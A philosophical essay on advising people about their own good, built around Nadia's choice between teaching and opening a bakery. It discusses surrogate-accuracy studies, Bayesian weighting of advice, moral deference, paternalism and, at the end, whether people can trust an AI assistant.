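Even if the theory is correct, Nadia's brother can't easily use it. He would have to know how the bakery would do, how tired and how proud she would be, and what else she could do with those years. Then he would have to work out what Nadia would want for herself if she knew all this. The consultant is probably better at predicting the outcomes, and the brother may be better at judging what she would want. But when he says "If you knew what I know, you'd stay", he may only have imagined what he would want in her place.

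The brother can partly test this by telling Nadia what he knows. If she understands it all, thinks about it for a week and still wants the bakery, he was wrong about how that information would affect her. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that even an ideal adviser could not reasonably want someone to acquire a desire that it would be irrational for that person to have, so what the adviser can want for them depends on what she could reliably convey to them. The brother should therefore look for reasons he can share with Nadia. He should also present them fairly, which might mean giving her both the closure rate and the survival rate.

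Sharing information won't help people who disagree about what makes a life good. Fletcher, in *Taking Prudence Seriously*, imagines two communities. In one, people advise those they love to develop their abilities only if this gives them the most enjoyment. In the other, people advise those they love to seek pleasure only where it goes with making the fullest use of their abilities. Advisers from the two communities could agree on every detail of Nadia's future and still give her opposite advice. On Railton's theory, the right advice depends on which life a fully informed Nadia would want, so knowing her well would help to settle the matter.

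### Starting from what she values

The philosopher Valerie Tiberius discussed how to help friends in a talk that the University of Oxford published as *Benefitting Friends and Idealized Theories of Well-Being* (2013). Tiberius thinks a person's good depends on her ideal self, for example on the values she would ideally have. Theories like this imply that helping a friend may require ignoring what she thinks is good for her. But the helper may know no more about the friend's ideal self than the friend does, and acting against her preferences can itself harm her.

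In later work, Tiberius describes wellbeing as fulfilling, over time, values that suit the person who holds them. A value is more stable than a passing want. It is something a person cares about, thinks worth caring about and takes into account in her plans. To help Nadia, her brother should start by finding out what she values and what she means by it. When she says she values security, she may mean a pension, or only that she never wants to have to borrow from him again. He can then ask whether her plans fit together. If she also values her choir, which rehearses until ten at night, he might ask how she will manage that and still get up at four.

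Tiberius and Daniel Haybron have proposed a related rule for governments, which they call pragmatic subjectivism. Under this rule, a government promoting its citizens' wellbeing should go by the citizens' own values, whichever theory of wellbeing is true. Even an official who is convinced that pleasure is the only good should work from what citizens value, partly because officials are badly placed to know better and partly out of respect for people who reject his view. Following the rule doesn't mean giving people whatever they choose, because people often choose against their own values, as when someone who values her health keeps buying cigarettes.

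The rule suits a brother less well than an official. He knows Nadia, has no power over her, and can argue with her if he thinks she undervalues friendship. But he can't be sure that his theory of wellbeing is correct, and he can learn a lot about her values by asking. It therefore seems right for him to start with her values, even if he later questions some of them.

Starting from a person's own values can go badly wrong if those values are the problem. Fletcher describes a man called Colin, raised in a cult, who believes he has to suffer for the sake of humanity. Escaping would satisfy none of his desires, but his life would go much better. A friend who adopted Colin's values would help him to suffer. Tiberius could reply that these values don't suit Colin. That is plausible, but the friend then has to judge which values do suit him, and could misjudge that too.

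Parents have to judge what is good for a child before she has many values of her own. In *Preference-Formation and Personal Good* (2006), Rosati observes that people have more desires than they can satisfy in one limited life, and that some pursuits are possible only when they are young. Parents who wait for a child to choose the violin may wait too long. But if they start her at five and she loves it at twenty, that doesn't prove they chose well, since she might have loved football just as much. They can at least watch what absorbs her and let her give up what they chose for her.

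Nadia's brother has had a little of this influence, since he has usually recommended the safer course when they discussed her big decisions. If she now says security matters to her, she may partly be repeating what he taught her, so he shouldn't take her answer as independent evidence that he was right.

### Choices that change what she values

In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make some choices in the usual way, because they can't imagine the outcome well enough to know how much they would value it. These choices lead to experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way, and also change what they care about. Having a first child is a real example, and Paul's imaginary one is becoming a vampire. Vampires may tell a person that they love their new life, but their tastes changed when they became vampires.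 Paul suggests that the person can instead ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become.

Nadia can imagine running a bakery more easily than being a vampire, because she already bakes and used to help on the family market stall. But ten years of working for herself could make her care more about independence and less about a pension, while ten more years of teaching could make her value the pension. She might end up glad of either choice, so her brother proves little by telling her that she will thank him one day.

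In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist considers someone who would prefer to be single if she married and would prefer to be married if she stayed single, so she could regret either choice. If preferences determine what is better for her, it is unclear which preferences an adviser should use.

Nadia's adviser can make some progress by looking for things she would mind whether she became a baker or a teacher. In either life, she would hate to be deep in debt, to be ill from lack of sleep or to lose touch with her friends. He can warn her about those without deciding which future self to believe.

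### Findings about people in general

The consultant's knowledge is mostly about other people. Alexandrova accepts that there is now a science of wellbeing and that its practitioners are experts, but gives two reasons why its findings might not apply to a particular person. The first is that the findings depend on value judgements. A researcher who measures wellbeing with a life satisfaction questionnaire assumes that it is good for a person to judge that her life meets an ideal she has adopted. Nadia can question that assumption without scientific training, though she should first consider why the researcher chose the measure.

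The other reason is that the findings are about kinds of people. Alexandrova thinks that research on people in specific circumstances, such as those caring for a chronically ill relative, is more informative than advice for everybody, such as to volunteer and choose a job one loves. But everyone belongs to many kinds at once. A single parent with psychosis may find studies of single parents and studies of psychosis, but none of people in both situations. Nadia might find research on people who start small businesses and on former teachers, but none on former teachers who start small businesses.

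The consultant then has to judge which findings apply to her, and he needs to know something about her to do this well. He might know that people who dislike uncertainty tend to be unhappy running a business, but need her or her brother to tell him how she copes when money is short.

### How well relatives know each other's wishes

Nadia's brother thinks he can judge what is good for her because he is close to her. Studies of surrogates who decide for patients partly test this confidence. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes how researchers arrived at the 68% accuracy reported in the 2006 review, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*. Because researchers can't ask an unconscious patient what he wants, they asked people to imagine being incapacitated, for example in a coma and on a breathing machine after a major stroke, and to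 say which treatments they would want. Each surrogate separately predicted the answers. The studies used 151 such scenarios and collected 19,526 pairs of answers.

Later research has found similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, with the middle half of studies between 64% and 75%.

These percentages may exaggerate how well surrogates know the individual patient. In 2013, *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about treatment for a stroke. The surrogates were right 76.5% of the time, but kappa, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

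The detailed results show that the surrogates could have done as well as they did by knowing what most people want. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted correctly for 96% of patients. Since 97.5% of the patients wanted the drug, a stranger who guessed that all of them did would have been right slightly more often. When the alternative to the drug was a procedure to remove the clot, surrogates were right for 87% of patients, and a stranger who guessed that everyone would refuse the procedure would have been right for 90.5%.

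Letting patients choose their surrogate doesn't seem to improve accuracy much. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* (2019) reports that, in the 2006 review, surrogates whom patients had picked were about as accurate as next of kin assigned by law. Patients presumably pick people they trust, so their trust was not much of a guide to who would predict best.

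The evidence on whether talking helps is mixed. The 2006 review found no significant benefit, and Meier and colleagues cite research in which discussion only made surrogates less likely to say that they didn't know. If so, a long talk with Nadia could make her brother more confident without making him more accurate. But the 2024 review includes two older studies with better results. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, earlier discussion was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates predicted better if they had listened to the patient discuss values with a member of the research team. Perhaps relatives hear more when somebody else asks the questions. Nadia's brother could try this by sitting in, with her permission, while the consultant asks what she wants.

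Doctors may not do better than relatives. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* (2026) cites a study in which the treatment orders in medical records matched patients' stated preferences only 30.2% of the time. Poor record-keeping could explain some of the mismatch, so the figure doesn't directly measure what the doctors knew.

All these studies test whether people know a patient's wishes, which may differ from what is good for the patient. In one study cited in the 2019 paper, 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's wellbeing than to the patient's preferences. When researchers interviewed 26 experienced surrogates for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five said they would not use an algorithm that predicted the patient's preferences, because they decided by the patient's best interests. Some relatives might therefore predict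 a patient's wishes wrongly because they were thinking about what would be best for the patient. The 2019 paper also reports a review in which family members predicted more accurately when researchers told them to decide as the patient would.

The surrogate studies are thus stronger evidence against a brother's claim to know what his sister wants than against his claim to know what would be good for her. A hedonist could hold that he knows what would be good for her even if he is wrong about what she wants. But on desire theories, and on Tiberius's view, what she wants or values is a large part of what he has to know. Being close to her doesn't guarantee that he judges her welfare well, so he would also need some other reason to think he does.

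### Asking someone who has already done it

In 2009, Gilbert and colleagues tested a different source of knowledge, another person's report of the same experience. They arranged five-minute speed dates for women at a university and asked each woman to predict how much she would enjoy hers. Some saw the man's photograph and read a profile of him, so they had to imagine the date. Others learned only how much one other woman had enjoyed her date with the same man. Those given the other woman's rating made errors about half as large. In a second experiment, people predicted how they would feel if a peer gave them an unflattering assessment of their personality. Those who knew only how a stranger had felt on receiving the assessment predicted their own feelings better than those who had read it in advance.

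Participants nevertheless expected the profile and the written assessment to be more useful. People seem to think their reactions are more individual than they are. Railton's theory would make the result less surprising, since he expects people with similar characteristics to have similar interests.

The experiments compared a stranger's report of how she had felt with a person's own imagination. No relative took part and the stranger gave no advice, so the experiments don't show that strangers give better advice than relatives. A baker who describes how she feels at three o'clock on an ordinary Tuesday is giving Nadia the kind of information that helped the women in the experiment. If the baker says "You should do it", she is making a judgement about Nadia, whom she has just met.

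A date lasts five minutes and a career lasts decades, so the results may not carry over. The women also rated a date with the same man, whereas no two bakeries are alike. Bakers who are still in business may be the ones the work suits, so Nadia should also talk to some who closed. And if the work has changed what bakers care about, they may report a satisfaction she could not yet share. Even so, if she asks six bakers how they feel and most give similar answers, their answers are better evidence of how she would feel than her brother's forecast of five years of despair.

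Her brother's knowledge of her may be most useful where she differs from the people she asks. Suppose several bakers tell her that managing staff is the worst part of the job. He may remember that at sixteen she ran the market stall with two unreliable cousins and enjoyed telling them what to do.

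## How far to follow advice about one's own good

Nadia has now heard from several bakers, her brother and the consultant, and they disagree. How much weight she should give each opinion depends partly on how often such opinions are right, and that part can be calculated. But some philosophers object to letting anyone else decide how one should live, however often that person is right.

### What the word "leave" is worth

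Suppose Nadia is 65% sure that staying at the school would be better for her, and an adviser tells her to leave. A simple model shows how sure she should be afterwards. In the model, she has only two options, and the adviser is equally accurate whichever is better. His evidence is also independent of hers, so he isn't repeating something she has already taken into account.

Imagine 2,000 women in Nadia's position. If her confidence is about right, 1,300 of them would be better off staying and 700 would be better off leaving. An adviser who says what he thinks, and is right 80% of the time, will correctly say "leave" to 560 of the 700 and mistakenly say it to 260 of the 1,300. Of the 820 women who hear "leave", 560, or 68%, would be better off leaving. Nadia has heard "leave" too, so her probability that leaving is better should rise from 0.35 to 0.68.

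This is an application of Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If p is the probability she gave to leaving beforehand and a is the adviser's accuracy, the new probability is pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a)). The same steps give these results for other advisers:

| Adviser who says "leave" | Hear it and should leave (of 700) | Hear it and should stay (of 1,300) | Probability that leaving is better |
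|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, right 80% of the time | 560 | 260 | 0.68 |
| Sincere, right 60% of the time | 420 | 520 | 0.45 |
| Sincere, right 30% of the time | 210 | 910 | 0.19 |
| Expert, right 90% of the time, who may be selling | 665 | 715 | 0.48 |

The adviser who is right 60% of the time should make Nadia less sure that she should stay, but he shouldn't change her mind. She started out 65% sure, so he would have to be right more than 65% of the time to change it.

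The expert in the last row is an excellent judge, but he earns a commission on new bakeries. There is an even chance that he says "leave" for the money, whatever is best for the woman he is advising. Otherwise he gives his sincere judgment, which is right 90% of the time. He therefore says "leave" to 95% of the women who should leave and 55% of the women who should stay. After hearing him say it, Nadia should put the probability that leaving is better at 0.48. Hearing it from a sincere adviser who was right only 63% of the time would have raised her probability by the same amount.

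Nadia's brother loves her, so she needn't wonder whether he is after a commission and can take his advice as his real opinion. But his sincerity doesn't make that opinion more accurate. If he is right 60% of the time, his advice is worth slightly less to her than that of an expert who may well be trying to sell her something.

The expert's advice is far stronger evidence when it goes against his interest. If he tells Nadia to stay, he must believe that staying is better, and the probability that leaving is better should fall to 0.06.

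### Regular mistakes and shared ones

An adviser who is right only 30% of the time is still useful if Nadia knows how often he is wrong. If he says "leave", she has more reason to stay, and if he says "stay", the probability that leaving is better rises to 0.56. She can use his advice without trusting him, because doing the opposite of what he recommends works as well as following someone who is right 70% of the time.

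Few people are so consistently wrong. Her brother probably leans one way, which breaks the assumption that he is equally accurate in both cases. Suppose he says "stay" to 95% of the people who should stay, but also to 80% of those who should leave. His "stay" should then raise Nadia's confidence in staying only from 65% to 69%. But if he ever said "leave", she should take it as seriously as the same advice from the adviser who is right 80% of the time, because something must have impressed him enough to overcome his caution.

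Nadia can correct for his caution in this way only if she knows how strong it is. She has little evidence, because people make few decisions this large. If he was wrong about two earlier choices, that proves little, since someone advising by coin toss would be wrong twice in a row a quarter of the time. He might also start arguing differently if he learned that she hears "stay" as "he's frightened again", and then her correction would no longer work.

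Nadia could ask more people instead. Suppose five friends, each right 60% of the time, all tell her to leave. If they reached their views independently, her probability that leaving is better should rise to 0.80. But perhaps all five got the idea from the same television series, in which people quit their jobs and prosper. Then whatever misled one would have misled the others, so their agreement is hardly more informative than a single opinion. Her probability should stay close to 0.45, the level that one friend's advice would justify.

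Her own opinion may not be independent either. If part of her 65% comes from her brother, she would count his view twice by becoming more confident when he tells her to stay.

Even a correct probability doesn't settle what Nadia should do, because one mistake may be worse than the other. If a good bakery would benefit her twice as much as a bad one would harm her, leaving is the better choice whenever the probability of a good one is above one third. In that case, she would already have had reason to leave before she asked anyone. An adviser can also change her decision by changing her view of how large the benefit and harm would be, and he may misjudge those too.

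### How people weigh advice in experiments

Psychologists study the same problem with judge-adviser experiments. A participant, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise the first one. In experiments that Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger published in 2000, people estimated the dates of historical events. They generally gave their own first guesses more weight than the advice, and were less accurate than they could have been. They also formed opinions of their advisers quickly, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

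This may be partly because people tend to know why they hold their own views but not why an adviser holds his. If so, Nadia will probably give too little weight to anyone who tells her what to do without explaining why. But people seldom ignore advice completely. Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer found in 1997 that people making judgments used some of the advice they were given, even when it came from someone with less experience of the task. Apparently they were reluctant to reject help altogether, which would be even harder to do when the help came from a brother.

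People are also bad at noticing what makes advice less valuable. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, participants compared two financial advisers and tended to prefer the one who expressed more extreme confidence, even though he was overconfident. In a 2009 study by Yaniv and colleagues, participants revised their estimates of the calories in foods after seeing other people's estimates. When the researchers chose those estimates so that they agreed, participants became more confident but less accurate. Agreement among Nadia's five friends could mislead her in the same way.

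Knowing about an adviser's conflict of interest helps less than one might hope. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar close up. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they recommended higher figures. They exaggerated further when the people they advised knew about the incentive. Those people discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

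The clearest evidence that people mistake kindness for knowledge comes from small children. Asheley Landrum, Candice Mills and Angie Johnston (2013) introduced preschoolers to a mean expert and a nice person with no expertise. The children tended to believe the nice person and think him knowledgeable. Adults are presumably better at telling kindness from knowledge, but a 1977 experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson suggests they aren't perfect at it. Students watched an interview with a lecturer who behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the warm version liked his looks and accent better, and most did not realise that their liking for him had affected those judgements.

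Neither experiment shows that Nadia overrates her brother's judgement because he loves her. Rating an accent is different from judging a forecast, and most judge-adviser experiments use strangers and questions with known answers. The surrogate studies are closer to her situation. They found that surrogates chosen by patients predicted the patients' wishes about as well as relatives assigned by law. It seems reasonable for Nadia to suspect that her brother's kindness leads her to overrate his accuracy somewhat.

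### The case against deferring on moral questions

So far, the only objection to following an adviser has been that he may be wrong. Many philosophers also object to deferring about morality even when the adviser is reliable, a view called pessimism about moral testimony. *In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa 2012) discusses an example from Alison Hills, a leading pessimist. Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat but comes to see that it raises moral issues. She asks a friend she knows to be reliable, who says that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor simply believes her.

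Hills objects that if Eleanor gives up meat only because her friend told her to, she does the right thing without understanding why eating meat is wrong. Hills thinks that both good character and moral credit for an action require doing the right thing for the right reasons.

Sarah McGrath argues that if there are moral facts, some people presumably know them better than others, just as some people know a city better than others. Asking someone else for the moral answer should then seem as ordinary as asking for directions. Since it doesn't, McGrath thinks we have some reason to doubt that there are moral facts of this kind.

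Sliwa replies that people take moral advice all the time and are often right to. A couple planning their wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the groom's richer parents to pay more than the bride's. They stand to save money, so they ask a friend who has nothing to gain. Advice can also help because some people are better at certain distinctions, as an experienced doctor sees a tumour in an X-ray where a student sees a smudge. Sliwa argues that the troubling examples are troubling for some reason other than the reliance on advice. When a man has to phone a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child, the problem is that he doesn't already know the answer.

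In *A plea for moral deference*, Sreenivasan (2015) argues that there is nothing inherently wrong with moral deference, though many philosophers who accept it still think there is. In the central example, a poor cousin is coming to town for a job interview and asks to stay. His host has a small flat and a baby, and can't tell whether it would be ungenerous to offer the floor instead of paying for a hotel. Sreenivasan sees no good objection to the host asking a friend who is a model of generosity and accepting the answer.

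Sreenivasan argues that there can be moral experts even if every normal adult can work out what is right, because people who are equally able to learn something may not have learned it equally well. Children know less about morality than their parents, and it would be odd if the difference disappeared on the day they came of age.

Brick (2024), in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity*, tested why it bothers people when someone defers to others on moral questions. In the second of two studies, 893 Americans read about Eleanor, who had either a moral question about meat or a question about how to cook it. She either accepted her friend's answer or looked into the matter herself and reached the same conclusion. On a seven-point scale, participants felt less positively about Eleanor when she deferred on the moral question (4.11) than when she looked into it herself (4.81). When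 the question was about cooking, both versions scored 4.94.

People were also less inclined to say that Eleanor was being true to herself when she deferred about morality, rating her 3.59 instead of 5.09. Statistically, this explained part of their lower opinion of her, though at 4.11 that opinion was still slightly above the neutral point. Brick also leaves open whether their reaction counts against deference, because people may have suspected Eleanor of adopting a view to fit in with her friend, and someone can defer without pretending that the view is her own.

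### Whether the case carries over to her own good

Hills's explanation doesn't apply easily to Nadia. If Nadia opens the bakery because the consultant told her it would be good for her, and it is, she hasn't missed out on moral credit. Fletcher (2016) points out in *Moral Testimony* that decisions about one's own good seem to involve nothing that matters in the way moral credit does. Understanding would still be useful to Nadia, because she will have to decide how large the shop should be and whether to open on Sundays, and she will decide badly if she has no idea why running a bakery suits her.

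Fletcher nevertheless thinks that deference about one's own good is problematic. People defer to their doctors every day, but usually about how to get something they already want, such as lower blood pressure. Suppose instead that a doctor tells a keen runner he would be better off giving up racing for slightly better health. If he accepts this only because she says it, he has let her decide what matters in his life, which seems strange.

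Many apparent cases of deference aren't pure. Fletcher discusses an example in which someone asks his mother whether to lend rent money to a friend who is addicted to heroin. When she says no, he can infer that she thinks the loan would let the friend put off facing his addiction, and he can use what he learns about the friend in his own reasoning. Similarly, if one of the bakers tells Nadia not to do it, she may gather that the hours are worse than she thought. Her deference would be pure only if she concluded that the bakery would be bad for her based solely on the baker's word.

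Fletcher explains the problem in terms of feelings. To judge that something is good for oneself is plausibly to judge that it is worth valuing, and people find it hard to start valuing something merely because someone tells them to. Similarly, a critic may convince a visitor that a painting is superb, but the visitor may still feel nothing when looking at it. If Nadia accepted the consultant's word that independence matters more for her than security, she might still care about security as much as before, and she would then be living by a judgement that didn't match her feelings.

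This does happen, but it seems more a reason for patience than against deferring. People often learn to value things by trying them on someone else's recommendation, as many do with olives or opera. Nadia could trust the consultant enough to spend a month in a bakery and see whether her feelings follow, but she shouldn't sign a ten-year lease in the hope that they will. If they don't follow during that month, she will have learned something about herself that he didn't know.

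Lewis (2020) considers attempts to explain away unease about moral deference by pointing to other kinds of deference that are troubling for the same reason, and argues that none of these attempts accounts for every troubling moral case. Even if Lewis is right, deference about one's own good could be troubling for other reasons. An obvious candidate is Nadia's authority about her own feelings, but that is a reason to doubt an adviser's accuracy, and it doesn't apply where he knows better.

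The reasons for taking moral advice apply fairly well to advice about one's own good. Nadia is tired of marking and has been daydreaming about ovens, so she may want the bakery to be a good idea, just as the couple want it to be fair to ask for more money. Someone without that wish might judge her prospects better. Sreenivasan's argument about learning applies only in part. An older person may know more about how people's lives tend to go, but Nadia has kept learning about her own life since she left home, and her parents may have learned little about it in that time.

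Covaci objects mainly to repeated deference, about one's own good as well as about morality. Someone who defers instead of thinking a question through gets no practice in deliberating. Doing this once does little harm, but if Nadia had taken her brother's word on her degree, her flat and her job, she might reach 34 with hardly any experience of deciding such things, and then need his advice even more. This seems the most convincing of the objections, partly because it applies even if he has been right every time. It still leaves room for some deference, since she can defer about the lease and save her energy for the questions she most needs practice in answering.

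### Advice as an invitation to trust, or as thinking together

Whether deference is a problem also depends on what the adviser is doing. In *Advising as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) treats advice as a special kind of telling. When Nadia's brother tells her that staying would be good for her, he invites her to trust him. If she reasonably does, his telling her gives her a reason to stay. If he tried to move her by threats or flattery instead, he would no longer be reasoning with her.

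On this account, Nadia can reasonably trust an adviser without proof that he is reliable, but she needs some evidence that he isn't acting purely from self-interest. Her trust is unreasonable if she has good evidence that he is untrustworthy, or if she ought to have such evidence, for instance because she avoided it out of laziness. She needn't look for faults in everyone who advises her, as long as she stays alert to them.

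Advice is sometimes evidence against the adviser. A near stranger who tells Nadia how to arrange her days is presuming to know her far better than he does. Hinchman also notes that too much eagerness to advise normally counts against someone, and mentions a local eccentric who spent weekend afternoons on a park bench under a sign offering free advice. Nadia might likewise count it against her brother if he calls five evenings in a row to advise her.

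Hinchman's account allows for advisers like Nadia's brother. He observes that parents of adult children often care enormously about them but can't judge accurately what is in their interests. In his terms, such parents care about their children but can't care *for* them, which requires competence as well as concern. They may be able to care for a child again if the child falls seriously ill and mainly needs to recover, because parents can judge that. By the same reasoning, Nadia's brother might advise her very well if she broke her leg.

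The presumption in favour of trust is sensible for everyday advice. It helps less with a decision as large as Nadia's, because she still wouldn't know how accurate to assume an adviser is, and the arithmetic shows how much depends on whether he is right 60% or 80% of the time. It also stops applying once she has reason to doubt him. She knows her brother was wrong about the school and the lease, so she can't reasonably keep taking his word about either.

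Habgood-Coote (2024), in *Thinking Together*, thinks that accounts like Hinchman's wrongly start from the case of an ignorant person who goes to a wise one in order to defer to him, when people often ask for advice from friends who know no more than they do. In one example, Fred is thinking of leaving his home town, but his partner is determined to stay. He goes to his friend Alex, who asks about the relationship, whether he has thought about how couples manage at a distance, and what his partner thinks. She makes no recommendation and gives him no information, but she helps him make up his mind. Habgood-Coote calls this advising without advice.

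Habgood-Coote proposes that advising someone means thinking through her problem with her as if both people shared it, while the decision remains hers. The adviser can argue with her and try to change what she wants, but he has to start from her aims and beliefs and stop when she has decided. In Habgood-Coote's example, a woman draws up a marathon training plan for a friend, then stops advising him and starts managing his life by ringing to wake him and dropping off his meals.

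On this view, people want different things from advisers. Someone who is out of her depth wants a recommendation, and has to find an adviser who is trustworthy and cares about her interests. Others want a fact they lack, company in an important decision, or practice in making decisions. Nadia could want a recommendation about the lease, need to know the price of flour, and want someone to talk to about whether to resign, all on the same afternoon.

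This seems a truer picture of advice between friends and relatives, and it lets her brother help despite his poor judgement. He could ask what she would miss about teaching without knowing whether she should leave. But thinking together doesn't fully protect her from his mistakes. If he asks "What will you do when it fails?", he is presuming that it will. If he asks about money every evening and never about boredom, he will steer her towards staying at the school without ever telling her to.

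He may also join in uninvited. Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, notes that people generally allow, and often expect, friends to give advice and tell hard truths that would be unwelcome from an acquaintance. Most people would give a brother the same licence. It entitles him to raise the subject, and perhaps to raise it again if he learns something new, but not to treat her decision as one they must make together.

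### Overruling her for her own good

Suppose Nadia has listened to her brother's advice and decides to take the lease. He rings the landlord, pretends to speak for her, and turns it down. He has now acted paternalistically by overruling her choice for her own good.

Mill's best-known argument against paternalism, in *On Liberty*, is that when the public interferes in a person's own affairs, it will probably interfere wrongly and in the wrong place. The Bayesian model adds a reason to think this applies to brothers too. Suppose Nadia has good grounds for being 90% sure that leaving is better, and her brother, who is right 80% of the time, thinks she should stay. If he tells her so and she weighs his opinion properly, her confidence falls to 69%, so she should still think leaving is probably better. If he cancels the lease, he acts on his opinion alone and ignores her evidence. An adviser who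 is right more often than not can still do harm by overruling people who would have taken his opinion into account.

Mill allowed some interference. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him choose. Philosophers often call pulling him back soft paternalism, since it protects people from choices they aren't making knowingly, whereas hard paternalism overrules choices they are. If Nadia were about to sign a lease without realising that it put her flat at risk, her brother could fairly take away the pen until she had read it.

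Sincere error is dangerous because a paternalist who is wrong about the facts can easily mistake a choice he dislikes for one the other person hasn't understood. While Nadia's brother wrongly believed that she was risking her flat without realising it, cancelling the lease would have seemed to him like pulling someone off a bridge she didn't know was broken. A paternalist should therefore tell the other person what he thinks she has missed if there is time, as there nearly always is with a lease.

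It is less obvious that his error makes the phone call a worse thing to have done. Nadia loses more, and has more to forgive, if the bakery would have thrived than if it would have failed within a year. But her brother did the same thing on the same evidence in both cases, so it would be odd to think much better of him because the bakery would have failed. His sincerity clears him of malice either way. If he didn't bother to read the lease, he was also careless, and carelessness is worse when he is taking a decision away from her than when he is giving his opinion.

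Even if the bakery would have failed, Nadia has reason to complain that the decision was hers and that he lied to take it from her. Seana Shiffrin explains this complaint by the paternalist's motive. He puts his judgement in place of hers on a matter that is hers to control, because he thinks his is better. That is insulting even if his judgement is better. Darwall's view that care without respect can become paternalistic leads to much the same conclusion.

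Sarah Conly disagrees, arguing in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people make such predictable mistakes in pursuing their own goals that governments may stop them when this does more good than harm, for example by banning cigarettes. Conly thinks that if respect means seeing people as they are, it needn't mean letting them ruin their health. The argument is most plausible where nearly everyone has the same goal and makes the same mistake. Few smokers want lung disease, but people who leave teaching want many different things, and Nadia's brother couldn't use a general rule to tell which of them are making a mistake.

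To test whether paternalism is wrong even when it involves no mistake, one would have to imagine a brother who was never mistaken about his sister's good. If running her own life is part of that good, he would know it and would hardly ever overrule her. *On Liberty* values choosing for oneself as part of human development, not only as a way of getting the right result. In medicine, *Deference, beneficence and the good life* argues similarly that respect for patients' autonomy and concern for their good together justify following their preferences, but that neither is enough alone. A doctor who considered a patient's good without asking what the patient valued would miss much of the relevant information.

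But this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose Nadia would never find out about the phone call and would be better off for it, even counting the loss of a choice of her own. A strict hedonist who cared only about results would have to approve of the call. Most people would still think her brother had wronged her, and they seem to be right. He could have told her everything he knew and let her decide. If he were never wrong, he could presumably persuade her easily, so he would have even less excuse for ringing the landlord.

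Shiffrin's account of paternalism also covers conduct that takes nothing from Nadia. In one example, someone refuses to help a friend put up shelves. The refusal is paternalistic if he makes it because he thinks she ought to become more self-reliant, but not if he is busy. An adviser who holds back what he knows so that Nadia can practise deciding for herself does something similar, unless she has asked him to. So does a brother who could easily lend her the money for an oven but refuses purely to keep her at the school. He is free to refuse, since the money is his, and he wrongs her much less than he would by ringing the landlord. He should at least tell her the real reason, so that she can argue with it or borrow from someone else.

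## Whether an AI assistant can care, and what developers ask of it

Nadia could also put her question to an AI assistant, a program trained on text to answer people in conversation. It can read the lease, check her budget and discuss her boredom with teaching at two in the morning. It might advise her to stay at the school, in much the same words as her brother, and add that it only wants what is best for her. She can believe her brother when he says this and still doubt his judgement, but she may wonder whether the assistant has any such wish.

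An assistant can wrongly estimate what is good for her, whether or not it has feelings or beliefs in the way her brother does.

### Trust without goodwill

Some philosophers think that Nadia can rely on an assistant but can't trust it. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) explains that trust, unlike reliance, involves expecting something of the other's motives or commitments, such as the goodwill that Baier required. If AI systems have no motives or commitments, calling one trustworthy is a category error. Nadia could be angry with an assistant that lost her savings, just as she could with a faulty oven, but it would not have betrayed her.

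One reply is that she is really trusting the people who built and tested the assistant, and they do have motives. This seems right, but her brother cares about her in particular, while the engineers have never heard of her. At best they resemble an official who cares equally for every resident of his city, and at worst they care only about getting good results on average.

Others point out that many people know they are talking to a machine and still experience the relationship as one of trust, but this doesn't show that assistants deserve that trust. Manzini and colleagues mention evidence that human-like behaviour may make up for low reliability in winning trust. If so, Nadia may go on trusting a warm assistant after mistakes that would have made her distrust a curt one.

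Their own argument is that reliance suits things that behave regularly, and AI systems are often too complex and opaque to predict. Because trust always involves uncertainty, they think the concept can apply to assistants even if crediting them with motives is a mistake. But uncertainty can't be enough for trust, since Nadia can't predict the weather either and she doesn't trust it. Her uncertainty explains why she needs a trustworthy adviser, but it gives her no reason to think the assistant is one.

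Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney (2026) argue in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, an article for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that AI systems do not feel, relate or care in the human sense, and that care is a relationship no technology can replicate. Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that an assistant that seems attentive and competent invites people to treat it as an adviser. This creates an adviser's responsibilities, which may fall on the company that built it. Erickson's argument doesn't depend on the assistant having feelings. It resembles Hawley's view that people can acquire commitments through what they lead others to expect, as the colleague who kept bringing lunch did.

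### Care as a pattern of behaviour

Someone who thinks feelings are irrelevant might say that an assistant has functional care for Nadia if it reliably does what care would lead a person to do. It would pick up signs of how she is doing, give them weight, and change its advice if it learned that something would harm her. Similarly, on a function-based account of trustworthiness, what matters is whether an adviser does the job that people need a trustworthy adviser to do, and goodwill is the usual way human beings come to do it.

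How far this is from real care depends on the theory. For Darwall, care is sympathetic concern, so an assistant without feelings could promote Nadia's good but couldn't care for her. Jones would ask whether the assistant treats the fact that Nadia is counting on it as a reason to act, or only behaves as if it did. Hawley's account is the easiest to extend, because it hardly depends on motives, and a company can take on commitments and fail to meet them.

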